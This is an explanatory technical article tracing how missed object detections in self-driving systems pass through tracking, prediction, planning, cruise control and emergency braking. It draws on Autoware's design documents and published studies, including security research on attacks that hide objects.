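# How Missed Object Detections Become Unsafe Driving Decisions

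## What is a missed detection, and what happens to it inside a driving system?

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a list of the objects its software has found around it, with their positions and speeds. A program called the object detector looks for these objects in each frame, which is one camera image or one sweep of a laser scanner. A missed detection, also called a false negative, occurs when the detector does not report a real object in a given frame. A run of misses is several consecutive frames in which the detector misses the same object.

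A missed detection is easiest to trace in a modular system, where separate programs do separate jobs and each passes its output to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as the dominant design of the past two decades, though since about 2024 parts of the industry have moved to single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) divides a modular system into sensing, perception, planning and control, and divides perception into detection, tracking and prediction. It notes that detection errors carry through to the later steps.

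### A stopped car, from sensor to brakes

Autoware is open-source driving software, and its public design documents make it possible to trace one object through the whole system. Suppose a car is stopped in the lane 60 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the car whose driving system is under study.

The default setup in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* relies on lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points marking where its pulses hit something. Some of these points lie on the rear of the stopped car. The detector, a neural network, processes the cloud within a square reaching 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction. For that one frame, it outputs the stopped car's position, orientation, shape and class ("car").

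A cruder routine runs alongside the object detector. It removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into clusters, so it can report that something is in the lane without recognising it as a car.

The tracker compares these reports across frames, gives the stopped car an identity and estimates its velocity, here about zero. The resulting record is called a track. Prediction then uses the lanes on the map to forecast where each tracked object will go. For an object such as the stopped car, Autoware's *Perception* lists the final output as an existence probability, a class, a position and velocity with their uncertainties, a shape and one or more predicted paths.

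The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. According to Autoware's *Planning*, it receives the object list, obstacle points without shape or velocity, and a grid marking areas the sensors cannot see. One planning module checks whether a stationary obstacle belongs to a class the vehicle should stop for and is close enough to the planned path. If so, Autoware inserts a stop point a set distance before the obstacle. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations.

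The controller turns the trajectory into a steering angle, a speed and an acceleration. Autoware's *Control* also has separate checkers, including automatic emergency braking, which read both the object list and the raw obstacle points.

If the detector misses the stopped car, the object list has no entry for it, not even a doubtful one that a cautious planner could take into account. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) observe in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that a miss leaves no trace at run time. Autoware reduces this problem by also sending the planner obstacle points through a route that does not depend on the neural network.

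### How a detector misses

A detection network proposes far more boxes than there are objects, gives each a confidence score, and discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Autoware's default lidar network keeps boxes that score at least 0.35, and one of its camera networks uses a threshold of 0.2. If the stopped car scores 0.34 on lidar, the system misses it even though the network proposed a box for it.

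The surviving boxes usually include several for the same object, so most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. In the version described in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the detector keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with what remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In the book's face-finding example, suppression reduces 60 boxes to 2, both on or very near a real face.

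The rule fails when two overlapping boxes belong to two real objects, typically pedestrians in a group. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports on a roadside lidar detector whose overlap limit of 0.3 removed detections of people standing less than a metre from someone else. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians alone increased the detector's mean average precision, a summary score between 0 and 1, from 0.075 to 0.43. Turning suppression off lowered it to 0.038 because the duplicates came back.

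This problem affects vehicles less in a top-down view, because two cars cannot occupy the same ground. In a camera image, however, a nearer car can cover much of a farther one. Some recent detectors omit the suppression step, but according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), omitting it does not by itself solve heavy occlusion.

Sometimes a detector misses an object because the sensor data contains too little signal. The object may be far away, dark, or behind fog, or the image may be too coarse. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector on the same driving images at 320 and 640 pixels, and show a bus that it misses at the lower resolution and finds at the higher. Faint objects also tend to get low scores, so they often fall below the detection threshold. When Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days and kept it at night, the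 detector missed 28 to 36% of objects.

### Recall, and what it costs to raise it

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If it reports 70 of 100 cars in view, recall is 0.70 and the miss rate is 0.30. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which concerns a warning device for pedestrians, links precision to how annoying the device is and recall to how safe it is.

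That holds only roughly for a car, because a phantom object can make it brake. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) found one phantom that persisted for 19 seconds ahead of the ego vehicle. By their estimate, reacting to it would have reduced the vehicle's speed by about 26 km/h in total.

Lowering the threshold lets in more of the faint real objects, but also more of the shadows and reflections that score about the same. Taylor and colleagues took an off-the-shelf camera detector and, for each weather or lighting condition, set the threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. In fog, rain, snow and sand, this produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On night scenes from another dataset, it produced between 43 and 117. The network had learned from general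 photographs and had no further training on road scenes, so a purpose-built detector would presumably produce fewer, but no planner could drive with a hundred false objects in its input.

The proposed remedy weighs misses against false alarms when deciding whether to keep a box. Let p be the probability that the box marks a real object, and let λ be the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. Dropping the box has an expected loss of λp, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system therefore keeps the box when λp ≥ 1 − p, or equivalently when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, it keeps boxes with at least a 50% chance of being real. With λ = 19, it keeps those with at least a 5% chance. The user must choose λ, and the formula cannot recover an object for which the network proposed no box.

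### Errors that resemble a miss

A late detection is a series of misses followed by a successful detection. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a detector that finds a car ten frames late as it pulls out of a driveway, by which time a collision may already have happened. At ten frames per second and 30 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 8 metres in ten frames. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an emergency braking system needs 22 metres at that speed, assuming poor grip.

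Sometimes a detector finds an object but assigns it the wrong class. Some evaluations, including that of Taylor and colleagues, count this as a miss because they require the class to match. On the road it may do no harm, since a planner that stops for both cars and trucks will still stop for a car labeled as a truck. But if the planner does not stop for the assigned class, the error is equivalent to a miss.

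A wrong position is harder to separate from a missed detection, because the line between the two is a convention. Kaul and colleagues match a detection to a real object if their centres lie within 2 metres. A car that the detector places 2.1 metres off therefore counts as missed, although they concede that a real planner could cope with the error. The direction of the error also matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) groups overestimated distance with outright misses as the errors most dangerous to planning, because overestimating the distance to an object makes the planner leave too little room.

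Occlusion means that something stands between the sensor and the object. A better detector will not help if the object is completely hidden, but the planner can still allow for a hidden object because Autoware's grid marks hidden areas as unknown rather than free. Partial occlusion is a major cause of ordinary misses. Feifel and colleagues list results for published pedestrian detectors on a standard test set. One of the best has a miss rate, averaged over several thresholds, of 8.7% on pedestrians who are at least 65% visible and 32.6% on the rest. The headline figure usually covers only the first group, and Feifel and colleagues object that this can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car.

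### Open loop, closed loop and a puzzle

Whether a miss matters depends on what the car does next, which can be tested in two ways. In open-loop testing, recorded data play back unaffected by the car's decisions. Cong and Luong use this method. For each recorded frame, they feed the detector's output to a simple braking rule and compare the resulting command with the one that the true objects call for.

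In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) passes detections to two planners that drive for 16 seconds and replan every half second from the car's current position. A car that brakes late is therefore closer to the obstacle at the next step, but may still recover. Even with perfect knowledge of the objects in camera view, one planner completed 89.7% of these drives without a failure such as an at-fault collision or a stall, and the other completed only 56.8%. Some failures are therefore not caused by perception errors. Papers differ in how they use "open-loop" and "closed-loop"; *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) calls its simulation open-loop because the other vehicles follow fixed paths, although the ego vehicle replans and moves accordingly.

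Detectors often miss objects, and most of the misses seem to do no harm. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection and tracking pipelines on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and found recall of only 0.60 to 0.70 for cars. For each missed object, they calculated the hardest braking that would have been needed to avoid it at any moment during the miss. For 70 to 84% of the missed objects, this was under 2 m/s², which is comfortable braking. The remainder overstates the danger, because their test for a possible collision ignores lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars in the critical range were off the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues offer these open-loop estimates for screening errors, not as proof of safety.

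Cong and Luong found the same loose link between detection and braking when they improved the input. Doubling the image resolution changed the quality of the braking decision in only 273 of 3,376 frames, and not always for the better. In one frame, the system used the sharper image to detect a bus it had missed, but placed the bus in the car's path when it was really to one side, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily.

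It would be a mistake to conclude that misses are harmless. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for perception errors that would make a planner crash in simulation, and found some that scored better on standard detection measures than almost anything a leading detector achieves on real data. A few errors at the wrong moment were enough. Counting misses therefore says little about risk, and the useful question is what happens to a particular miss on its way to the brakes. The links it has to pass through are these:

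1. The sensor receives too little signal from the object. A second sensor of another kind, such as radar beside a camera, may still pick it up.
2. The detector gives the object a score below the threshold, or suppresses its box in favour of a neighbour's. A parallel detector, such as one that clusters raw lidar points, can still report it.
3. The tracker finds no detection to match an existing track. It can coast, predicting the object's position across a short gap, until its rules delete the track. If no detector has ever reported the object, there is no track to coast.
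4. Prediction forecasts a path for every track it receives. A coasting track with a sound velocity gets a usable forecast, one with a poor velocity gets a misleading one, and a lost track gets none.
5. The planner may keep a recently vanished obstacle in its plan for a time, or stop for raw obstacle points. Otherwise it plans as though the lane were free.
6. The controller follows the trajectory, right or wrong. Only a separate check, such as emergency braking with its own view of the obstacle points, can overrule it at this stage.
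7. On the road, distance, speed and the reactions of other drivers decide the rest. The detector may find the stopped car again while there is still room to brake, or it may not.

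## How does a missed detection become a lost track?

A tracker can keep a track through a short run of missed detections, but only for as long as its deletion rule allows. In published trackers, this limit ranges from about 0.2 to 2 seconds.

### One cycle of a tracker

*3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a tracker meant to be very simple and still perform well, and its design shows the usual steps of tracking clearly. The tracker takes boxes from a lidar detector and repeats the same cycle every frame, which is ten times a second on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings.

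The tracker begins each cycle by predicting where each tracked object is now. Each track holds a position, size, heading and velocity, and the tracker moves it forward assuming the velocity has not changed since the last frame. A car 30 metres ahead that is pulling away at 5 m/s should be 30.5 metres ahead a tenth of a second later.

The tracker then compares every predicted box with every new detection, by overlap or by the distance between centres, and looks for the set of pairs with the best total score. It rejects pairs whose boxes are too far apart. Sadeghi and colleagues used a tracker with a limit of 2 metres.

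Where a track and a detection match, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with a noisy measurement, corrects the track:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K is between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the detection, and near 0 when the detection is much less certain than the prediction. If the tracker predicts 30.5 metres, the detector reports 30.9 and K is 0.5, the filter adds half of the 0.4-metre difference to the prediction, giving a new position of 30.7 metres. It also uses this difference to correct the velocity.

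A track without a matching detection coasts, meaning its predicted position becomes its current position. The next prediction starts from there, and the uncertainty grows with every frame.

A tracker must also decide when to create and delete tracks. A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or a false positive, so Weng and colleagues create a track only after it has matched in three further frames. When an existing track has no matching detection, the object may have left the scene or the detector may have missed it, so they delete the track only after two frames without a match.

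In tests on KITTI's cars, with errors counted frame by frame, keeping unmatched tracks for one frame instead of two raised the number of missed cars from 788 to 964. Keeping them for three frames lowered it only to 775, while false objects rose from 365 to 503. Creating tracks without the three-frame wait cut the misses to 693 but more than doubled the false objects, to 797. The original settings, which kept unmatched tracks for two frames and waited three frames to create new ones, gave the best score on a benchmark that counts a false object and a missed car as equally bad, but there is no reason to weigh them equally in planning.

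### How long a track survives without detections

According to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), the most common deletion rule is to drop a track after a fixed number of missed frames. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) still uses this rule. The number varies widely. *aUToTrack* (2019) describes a system for a university driving competition, and *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) describes a research tracker that combines radar and camera. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) takes its settings from a recommendation in earlier work.

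| Tracker | Confirms a new track after | Deletes a confirmed track after |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 3 further matches | 2 missed frames (0.2 s) |
| *aUToTrack* | a trial period that one miss ends | 5 missed frames |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 1 detection | 1 s |
| *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* | 5 frames | 20 missed frames, or sooner if the object has been visible too rarely |
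| Jia and colleagues | 6 frames (0.2 s) | 60 missed frames (2 s) |

Some trackers keep a score instead of a count. The baseline in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced a large public set of recordings from Waymo's cars, adds the detector's confidence to a track's score at each match, up to a maximum of 3, and subtracts 0.3 at each miss. A track with the maximum score falls to zero after ten misses. A car detected three times with a confidence of 0.5 has a score of only 1.5, which falls to zero after five. The rule therefore gives the least time to objects that are newly found or detected with low confidence, although they need it most.

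Another variant, used by a tracker called SimpleTrack, makes use of boxes that the detector would normally discard. SimpleTrack first matches tracks to confident detections, then lets a low-confidence box keep an unmatched track alive. Under such a rule, with a threshold of 0.35, a box that scores 0.34 on a stopped car could not start a track, but it could keep the car's existing track alive.

### Why nine misses in a row are not a freak event

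*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) studies a system whose tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses at ten frames a second. How often that happens depends far more on whether one miss makes the next more likely than on the miss rate.

In uncrowded scenes from the KITTI dataset, a lidar detector missed a car directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. Allowing for sampling error raised the figure to 6.7%. If misses were independent across frames, the probability of missing the car in nine given frames would be 0.067⁹, or about 3 in 100 billion.

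If the miss rate stays at 6.7% but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the detector misses nine given frames in a row with probability 0.067 × 0.9⁸, or about 3 in 100. That is about a billion times higher than if the misses were independent. Recall is the same in both cases, but for a car that stays in view, persistent misses would produce a run of nine about once in 35 seconds, compared with about once in 125 years for independent misses.

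The value of 0.9 is an illustration, and using 0.5 instead changes the probability to roughly 1 in 4,000. Even a much worse detector is very unlikely to miss nine times in a row if its misses are independent. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the nine-miss rule for an off-the-shelf camera detector and arrived at a miss rate of about 23%, after excluding conditions in which they judged the detector unreliable. At that rate, the probability of nine independent misses is about 2 in a million.

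Real misses cluster. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever hid the object in one, such as distance, darkness or a parked van, is usually still there in the next. Salay and colleagues say this depends on the cause, since rain may disturb each frame separately, whereas a car that is hard to detect because of its reflectivity stays that way from frame to frame. Their own estimate treats misses as independent, including the 14 misses they think it takes to hit a stopped car, but they concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame.

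The best evidence on how long the gaps last comes from *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The paper counted how often a standard tracker gave a vehicle a new identity partway through Waymo's recordings, which run at ten frames a second. In 2,890 of 2,891 cases, the tracker had deleted the old track too early. Keeping tracks alive for 50 frames without a detection, instead of 2, cut these identity changes by a factor of 20, and keeping them even longer removed up to 17% of the rest. Some vehicles therefore went undetected for more than five seconds. Many were behind something or out of view, so not all of these gaps were detector errors.

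In one of their examples, the detector missed a car for 13 frames. Under the rules in the table, the tracker of Sadeghi and colleagues would coast for ten frames, drop the car for three and restore it at the first new detection. The tracker of Weng and colleagues would coast for two frames, drop the car for eleven, and leave it out for three more while confirming the new track. This second tracker would leave the planner without the car for about 1.4 seconds, slightly longer than the detector missed it.

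Wang and colleagues responded by never deleting a track, which cut identity changes from 2,891 to 114. To keep its guesses from counting as false objects, their tracker holds coasting tracks in memory but outputs only tracks with a detection in the current frame. The planner therefore benefits less than the drop in identity changes suggests, and the share of vehicles missing from the output hardly moved, from 33.5% to 33.4%. For driving, a tracker would also have to pass the coasting tracks to the planner, with a measure of how reliable they are.

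### The cost of coasting

Coasting works while the object keeps moving as before. Suppose the car in front starts to brake at 5 m/s² just as the detector loses it. The tracker keeps moving the track forward at the car's old speed, so after t seconds the track is ½ × 5 × t² metres too far ahead. That is 0.6 metres after half a second, 2.5 metres after one second and 10 metres after two. After one second, the track's speed is also 5 m/s too high. The car appears farther away and faster than it is, just when the ego vehicle should be braking.

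The error can also stop the tracker from matching the car to its old track when the detector finds it again. With a matching limit of 2 metres, the car is too far from the track to be matched after 0.9 seconds. If the detector finds it then, the tracker treats it as a new object, and the object list briefly contains two cars instead of one. A looser limit helps. When Wang and colleagues accepted matches with an overlap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the share of mismatched vehicles fell from 0.39% to 0.01%. They found only one case in the whole validation set where the looser limit confused neighbouring cars.

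A track also drifts when the car does not brake, because the velocity estimate is never exact. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the resulting position error grows in proportion to the number of frames without a detection. If each position estimate is uncertain by one pixel, the paper's formula gives an error of about 14 pixels after ten frames. The paper describes this as the size of the object, which is a little strong, since a pedestrian near the camera in its example is about 50 pixels wide.

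They also found that a tracker often loses an object again soon after recovering it, because the filter's velocity estimate goes wrong during the gap. They correct this by drawing a path between the last detection before the gap and the first one after it, then rerunning the filter along that path as though the object had been detected throughout. The correction comes only after the detector finds the object again, so it doesn't help the planner during the gap.

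### The cost of starting again

Deleting a track also deletes its velocity estimate. In Weng and colleagues' design, the object's new track starts at zero velocity, and the tracker has to estimate the real velocity from a series of noisy positions.

The simplest velocity estimate divides the change in position between two frames by the time between them. Cao and colleagues give the variance of its error as 2σ²/Δt², where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and Δt is the time between frames. *Factor Graph based 3D Multi-Object Tracking in Point Clouds* (2020) assumes that σ is about 0.2 metres. With Δt = 0.1 seconds, the typical velocity error is √2 × 0.2 / 0.1, or about 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), which is enough to make a parked car seem to be rolling into the road. A higher frame rate makes the estimate worse, because the same position error is divided by a shorter time.

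Fitting over more frames reduces the velocity error. A straight line fitted through five frames has a velocity error of about 0.6 m/s, and one through ten frames about 0.2 m/s. Collecting the five frames takes 0.4 seconds, in addition to the time the object was already missing.

A young track also coasts inaccurately. If the detector loses the object again while the track's estimated velocity is still wrong by 2.8 m/s, its position will be off by 2.8 metres after one second, a larger error than in the braking example. Two short runs of misses close together can therefore do more damage than expected from their length.

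Some systems avoid part of this problem by not relying on positions alone. The camera-based detector in *DORT* (2023) also estimates each object's velocity, and the tracker uses that estimate to match detections to tracks and to predict an object's position when a detection is missed. The tracker still deletes a track after more than two consecutive misses.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how losing an object's velocity affects driving. They connected a simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and simulated a pedestrian crossing the road. Apollo received a correct detection in every frame, but with a set probability the tracker lost the object and treated the next detection as a new one. As that probability approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's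 velocity, failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. They modelled this case on the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

When the ego vehicle was following another car, frequent short losses did much less harm. The car ahead was already in the ego vehicle's path, so its position alone was reason enough to slow down. Misses in these runs came from a two-state model like the one above, in which an object switches between detected and missed. Success improved as Apollo received detections of the car in a larger share of frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the longest gap mattered much more.

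### Misses that someone causes on purpose

Security researchers have studied the same rules by asking how many misses an attacker would have to cause. Jia and colleagues examined the two-second rule, under which the tracker deletes an object after the detector misses it in 60 consecutive frames. They concluded that an attack that only hides the object would need to succeed in more than 98% of frames, which no attack known at the time could do. By the same calculation as for natural misses, an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames would last through all 60 only about 30% of the time, assuming the frames are independent.

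Tracking protects well against missed detections only when the tracker keeps a track through many missed frames. A tracker that deletes a track after two missed frames offers far less protection. Jia and colleagues also found that a tracker is much easier to mislead with a wrong position than with a missing one, since it uses every matched position to correct its estimate of the object's velocity. In their tests, wrong positions in two or three frames were enough on average.

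Later work studied the whole vehicle rather than just the tracker. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three published methods of hiding objects against four detectors, with tracking, planning and control included. It identified limitations that kept these methods from having much effect on the vehicle, and proposed a new method designed for the whole system.

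Few missed detections are needed to cause a crash when positions can be wrong as well. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for errors that lead a planner to crash. In a left-turn scenario, their search started with 48 missed detections and ended with one, combined with position errors that averaged 6 centimetres. In several cases, the errors shifted an object's position step by step, which pulled the track away from the real car. Random changes to these sequences soon made the crashes disappear, so the crashes depend on close timing. Sadeghi and colleagues could not say how often such a sequence would arise by chance.

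## What do the planner and the controller do when an object disappears?

When a tracker deletes a track, the planner receives an object list that omits the object and doesn't indicate that anything was removed. The planner then plans as though the road were clear where the object was, and the controller carries out the plan.

### Why unreported space counts as free

A planner works out its action from the objects on its list. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, write out the rule for a simple braking controller. Each object gets a braking demand d, which rises with the urgency of slowing down for it, and the largest demand decides:

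action = q(max d)

The function q compares the demand with fixed thresholds and returns one of three actions: keep speed, slow down or brake hard. When the object list is empty, the largest demand is defined as zero, so q returns "keep speed". This definition implies that space with no reported objects is free, so that assumption needs no separate rule.

The same rule explains why many misses don't change the vehicle's action. If a truck and a car each require hard braking, the vehicle still brakes hard when one of them is missed. Pham and colleagues find the places where a miss would matter by adding a hypothetical object to the list at each point of a grid and checking whether the action changes. For a braking controller, these points form a corridor ahead of the ego vehicle. The corridor shortens once the vehicle is slowing down and disappears when it is already braking hard.

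A planner could instead treat all unknown space as occupied. *An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018), a paper on small drones, calls this choice pessimistic and treating unknown space as free optimistic. It describes the optimistic choice as "inherently unsafe" even with fast replanning, and its drones always plan to stop inside space they have observed to be free.

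Assuming the worst about hidden objects can make a car brake when the road is clear. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulated a car with a worst-case safety filter approaching the crest of a hill. After two seconds the filter braked hard, whether or not a stationary vehicle stood behind the crest. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that guarding against every hidden object, without further assumptions about it, leads to over-defensive driving.

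Missed detections often happen in space the sensors can see, so caution about hidden space would not solve the problem. The planner in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) weighs how likely each object is to exist, but this does not help with a missed object, which has no entry to weigh.

Developers often tune planners on perfect object lists, which hides how the planners respond when an object disappears. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system that reads exact positions and speeds from the simulator, and acknowledges that the system's thresholds may be too tight once perception is imperfect.

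### The car ahead vanishes

Adaptive cruise control shows the effect of a miss most directly, because it has one rule for an open road and another for following. In the version described in *A Note on the Security of ITS* (Sayad Haghighi, 2023), the system tracks the driver's chosen speed as long as the car ahead is farther away than a safe distance, which is a fixed spacing plus a time gap multiplied by the ego vehicle's speed. When the car ahead is closer than that, the system holds the safe distance instead. If the object list contains no lead car, the controller in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) stops correcting its distance and corrects only its speed.

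The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, makes it possible to calculate the size of the change. *Argus* (2025) gives it as:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the lead car and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s\* depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. If the lead car is missing from the list, the last term in the brackets disappears and only the desired speed matters.

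Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a desired speed of 30 m/s, and a car 30 metres ahead is 5 m/s slower. With illustrative values of 2 metres for s₀, 1.5 seconds for T, 1.5 m/s² for a and 2 m/s² for b, the desired gap is 61 metres and the formula gives a braking rate of 5 m/s². If the lead car disappears from the object list, the formula instead gives an acceleration of 1.2 m/s². After half a second, the ego vehicle is 3.1 m/s faster and 0.8 metres closer to the car ahead than if it had kept braking. After a full second, it is 6.2 m/s faster and 3.1 metres closer.

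*Argus* calls this formula a common component of rule-based driving systems. On the nuPlan benchmark, a planner built around it scored 0.73 in closed loop, compared with 0.47 for a learned planner, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). Not every system speeds up after losing its target. Lin and Eskandarian (2019) report in *Integrating Inter-vehicular Communication, Vehicle Localization, and a Digital Map* that following systems usually hold a constant speed instead. This response is milder than accelerating, but it still releases the brakes.

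*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a November 2022 test of a modified Toyota RAV4 in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The car's controller calculated three limits on acceleration and applied the lowest, but all three depended on measurements of the same lead car. When the front sensor lost that car, the controller could greatly overestimate the gap and overshoot. The sensor lost the lead car several times during the experiment. Hills, curves, limited range or a radar fault can all cause such a loss.

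The revised controller remembered the last measured gap and speed. Holding these values indefinitely created a new risk, because the car could settle into driving slower than the traffic and stay too far back for the radar to find the lead car again. The final version therefore lets the remembered gap grow slowly.

The lead car can also leave the lane and reveal an obstacle the detector has not yet found. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot accelerated after the car ahead changed lanes, and recognised the next vehicle too late.

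### A left turn across an unseen car

In an unprotected left turn, the ego vehicle crosses oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) sets out the conditions for starting one: the signal must permit the turn, the crosswalk must be clear, and the oncoming vehicle's time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) must be at least a set threshold. If the detector has missed the oncoming car, there is no time to collision to compare with the threshold, and the turn goes ahead.

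A late detection can have the same result. If new tracks start at zero velocity, as in Weng and colleagues' design, a car waiting at the junction at first registers an oncoming car as stationary and calculates an infinite time to collision. This is one reason *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) singles out detection range and the delay in setting up a track as perception requirements for a left turn.

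Once a car has begun to turn, it has few ways to avoid an oncoming vehicle. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a car that turns at 4.5 m/s across lanes 4 metres wide and tries to stop only if it detects an oncoming vehicle. A car 5 metres long needs about two seconds to clear one such lane, and an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in that time. Stopping may leave the turning car in the other car's path. According to the analysis, even an evasive manoeuvre does not guarantee safety in the worst case.

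*AutoCast* (2021) simulated crashes in which a truck hid an oncoming car as the ego vehicle began to turn. When the oncoming car was travelling fast, it could not brake in time. The cause was occlusion rather than a detector error, but the planner receives the same object list in both cases.

### A lane change into an occupied lane

A common rule, used in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (2019), lets the ego vehicle change lanes only if the vehicle that would then be behind it would not have to brake harder than a safe limit. A follower 10 metres back and 10 m/s faster would have to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, so a limit of 4 m/s² would forbid the lane change. If the detector misses that follower, the rule allows the lane change.

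A miss can also make the move more attractive. The rule picks the permitted option that gains the most acceleration for the vehicles involved. A lane with a missed car looks emptier than it is, so the ego vehicle would seem to gain more by moving there.

Detecting vehicles to the rear also matters when a car changes lanes. For a car driving straight on, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) found that missing a vehicle behind it had no effect on the plan. Before a lane change, the evaluation in *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* considers up to two vehicles ahead and two behind in each lane. Emergency braking offers little protection during a lane change, because the US standard (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register) requires it to react to vehicles ahead and pedestrians,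 but not to a car alongside.

### Emergency braking when the object comes back

Automatic emergency braking is meant to catch the planner's mistakes. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports that it is now nearly universal on new cars in the United States, where carmakers have met a voluntary commitment covering vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The federal standard is stricter, and *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports a proposal to move its deadline from 2029 to 2031.

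Simple automatic emergency braking systems brake when time to collision falls below a threshold. The model in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) brakes with full force below 0.6 seconds. Adaptive cruise control relies more on headway, which *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) defines as the distance to the lead car divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Two cars 36 metres apart, both travelling at 20 m/s, have a headway of 1.8 seconds and an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. Cruise control maintains the distance in normal following, and emergency braking acts only when the gap is shrinking fast.

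Both rules need an object on the list, and the time-to-collision rule also needs the closing speed. When a lost car reappears as a new track, its velocity may restart at zero. If the tracker measures velocity relative to the ego vehicle, the gap then appears constant and the rule does not brake. If it measures velocity relative to the road, a moving car appears stationary and the rule may brake too early. Either way, the rule can't work properly until the tracker has a new velocity estimate.

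Some systems deliberately add a further delay because a detection in a single frame may be false. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that relies partly on urgent readings in consecutive scans. In simulated crossings, it braked in only 1.1% of harmless trials, but it did not brake in 24% of the collisions it could have avoided. The Uber test vehicle in the Tempe crash had a one-second delay, also intended to limit false alarms. When an object disappears and returns, such a check may have to start over.

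### What happened in simulated highway driving

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured the effect on both kinds of controller. Emergency braking had a threshold of 1.2 seconds, and cruise control kept a headway of at least 1.8 seconds. The researchers first simulated six driving scenarios 120 times each without errors, and highway following produced no collisions. They then repeated the scenarios with errors of the kind an attacker could cause by placing objects near the road.

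In highway following, making the lead car disappear for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as new and restarted its hazard estimate. On average, braking started 0.6 seconds after the true distance crossed the braking threshold. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the ego vehicle came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

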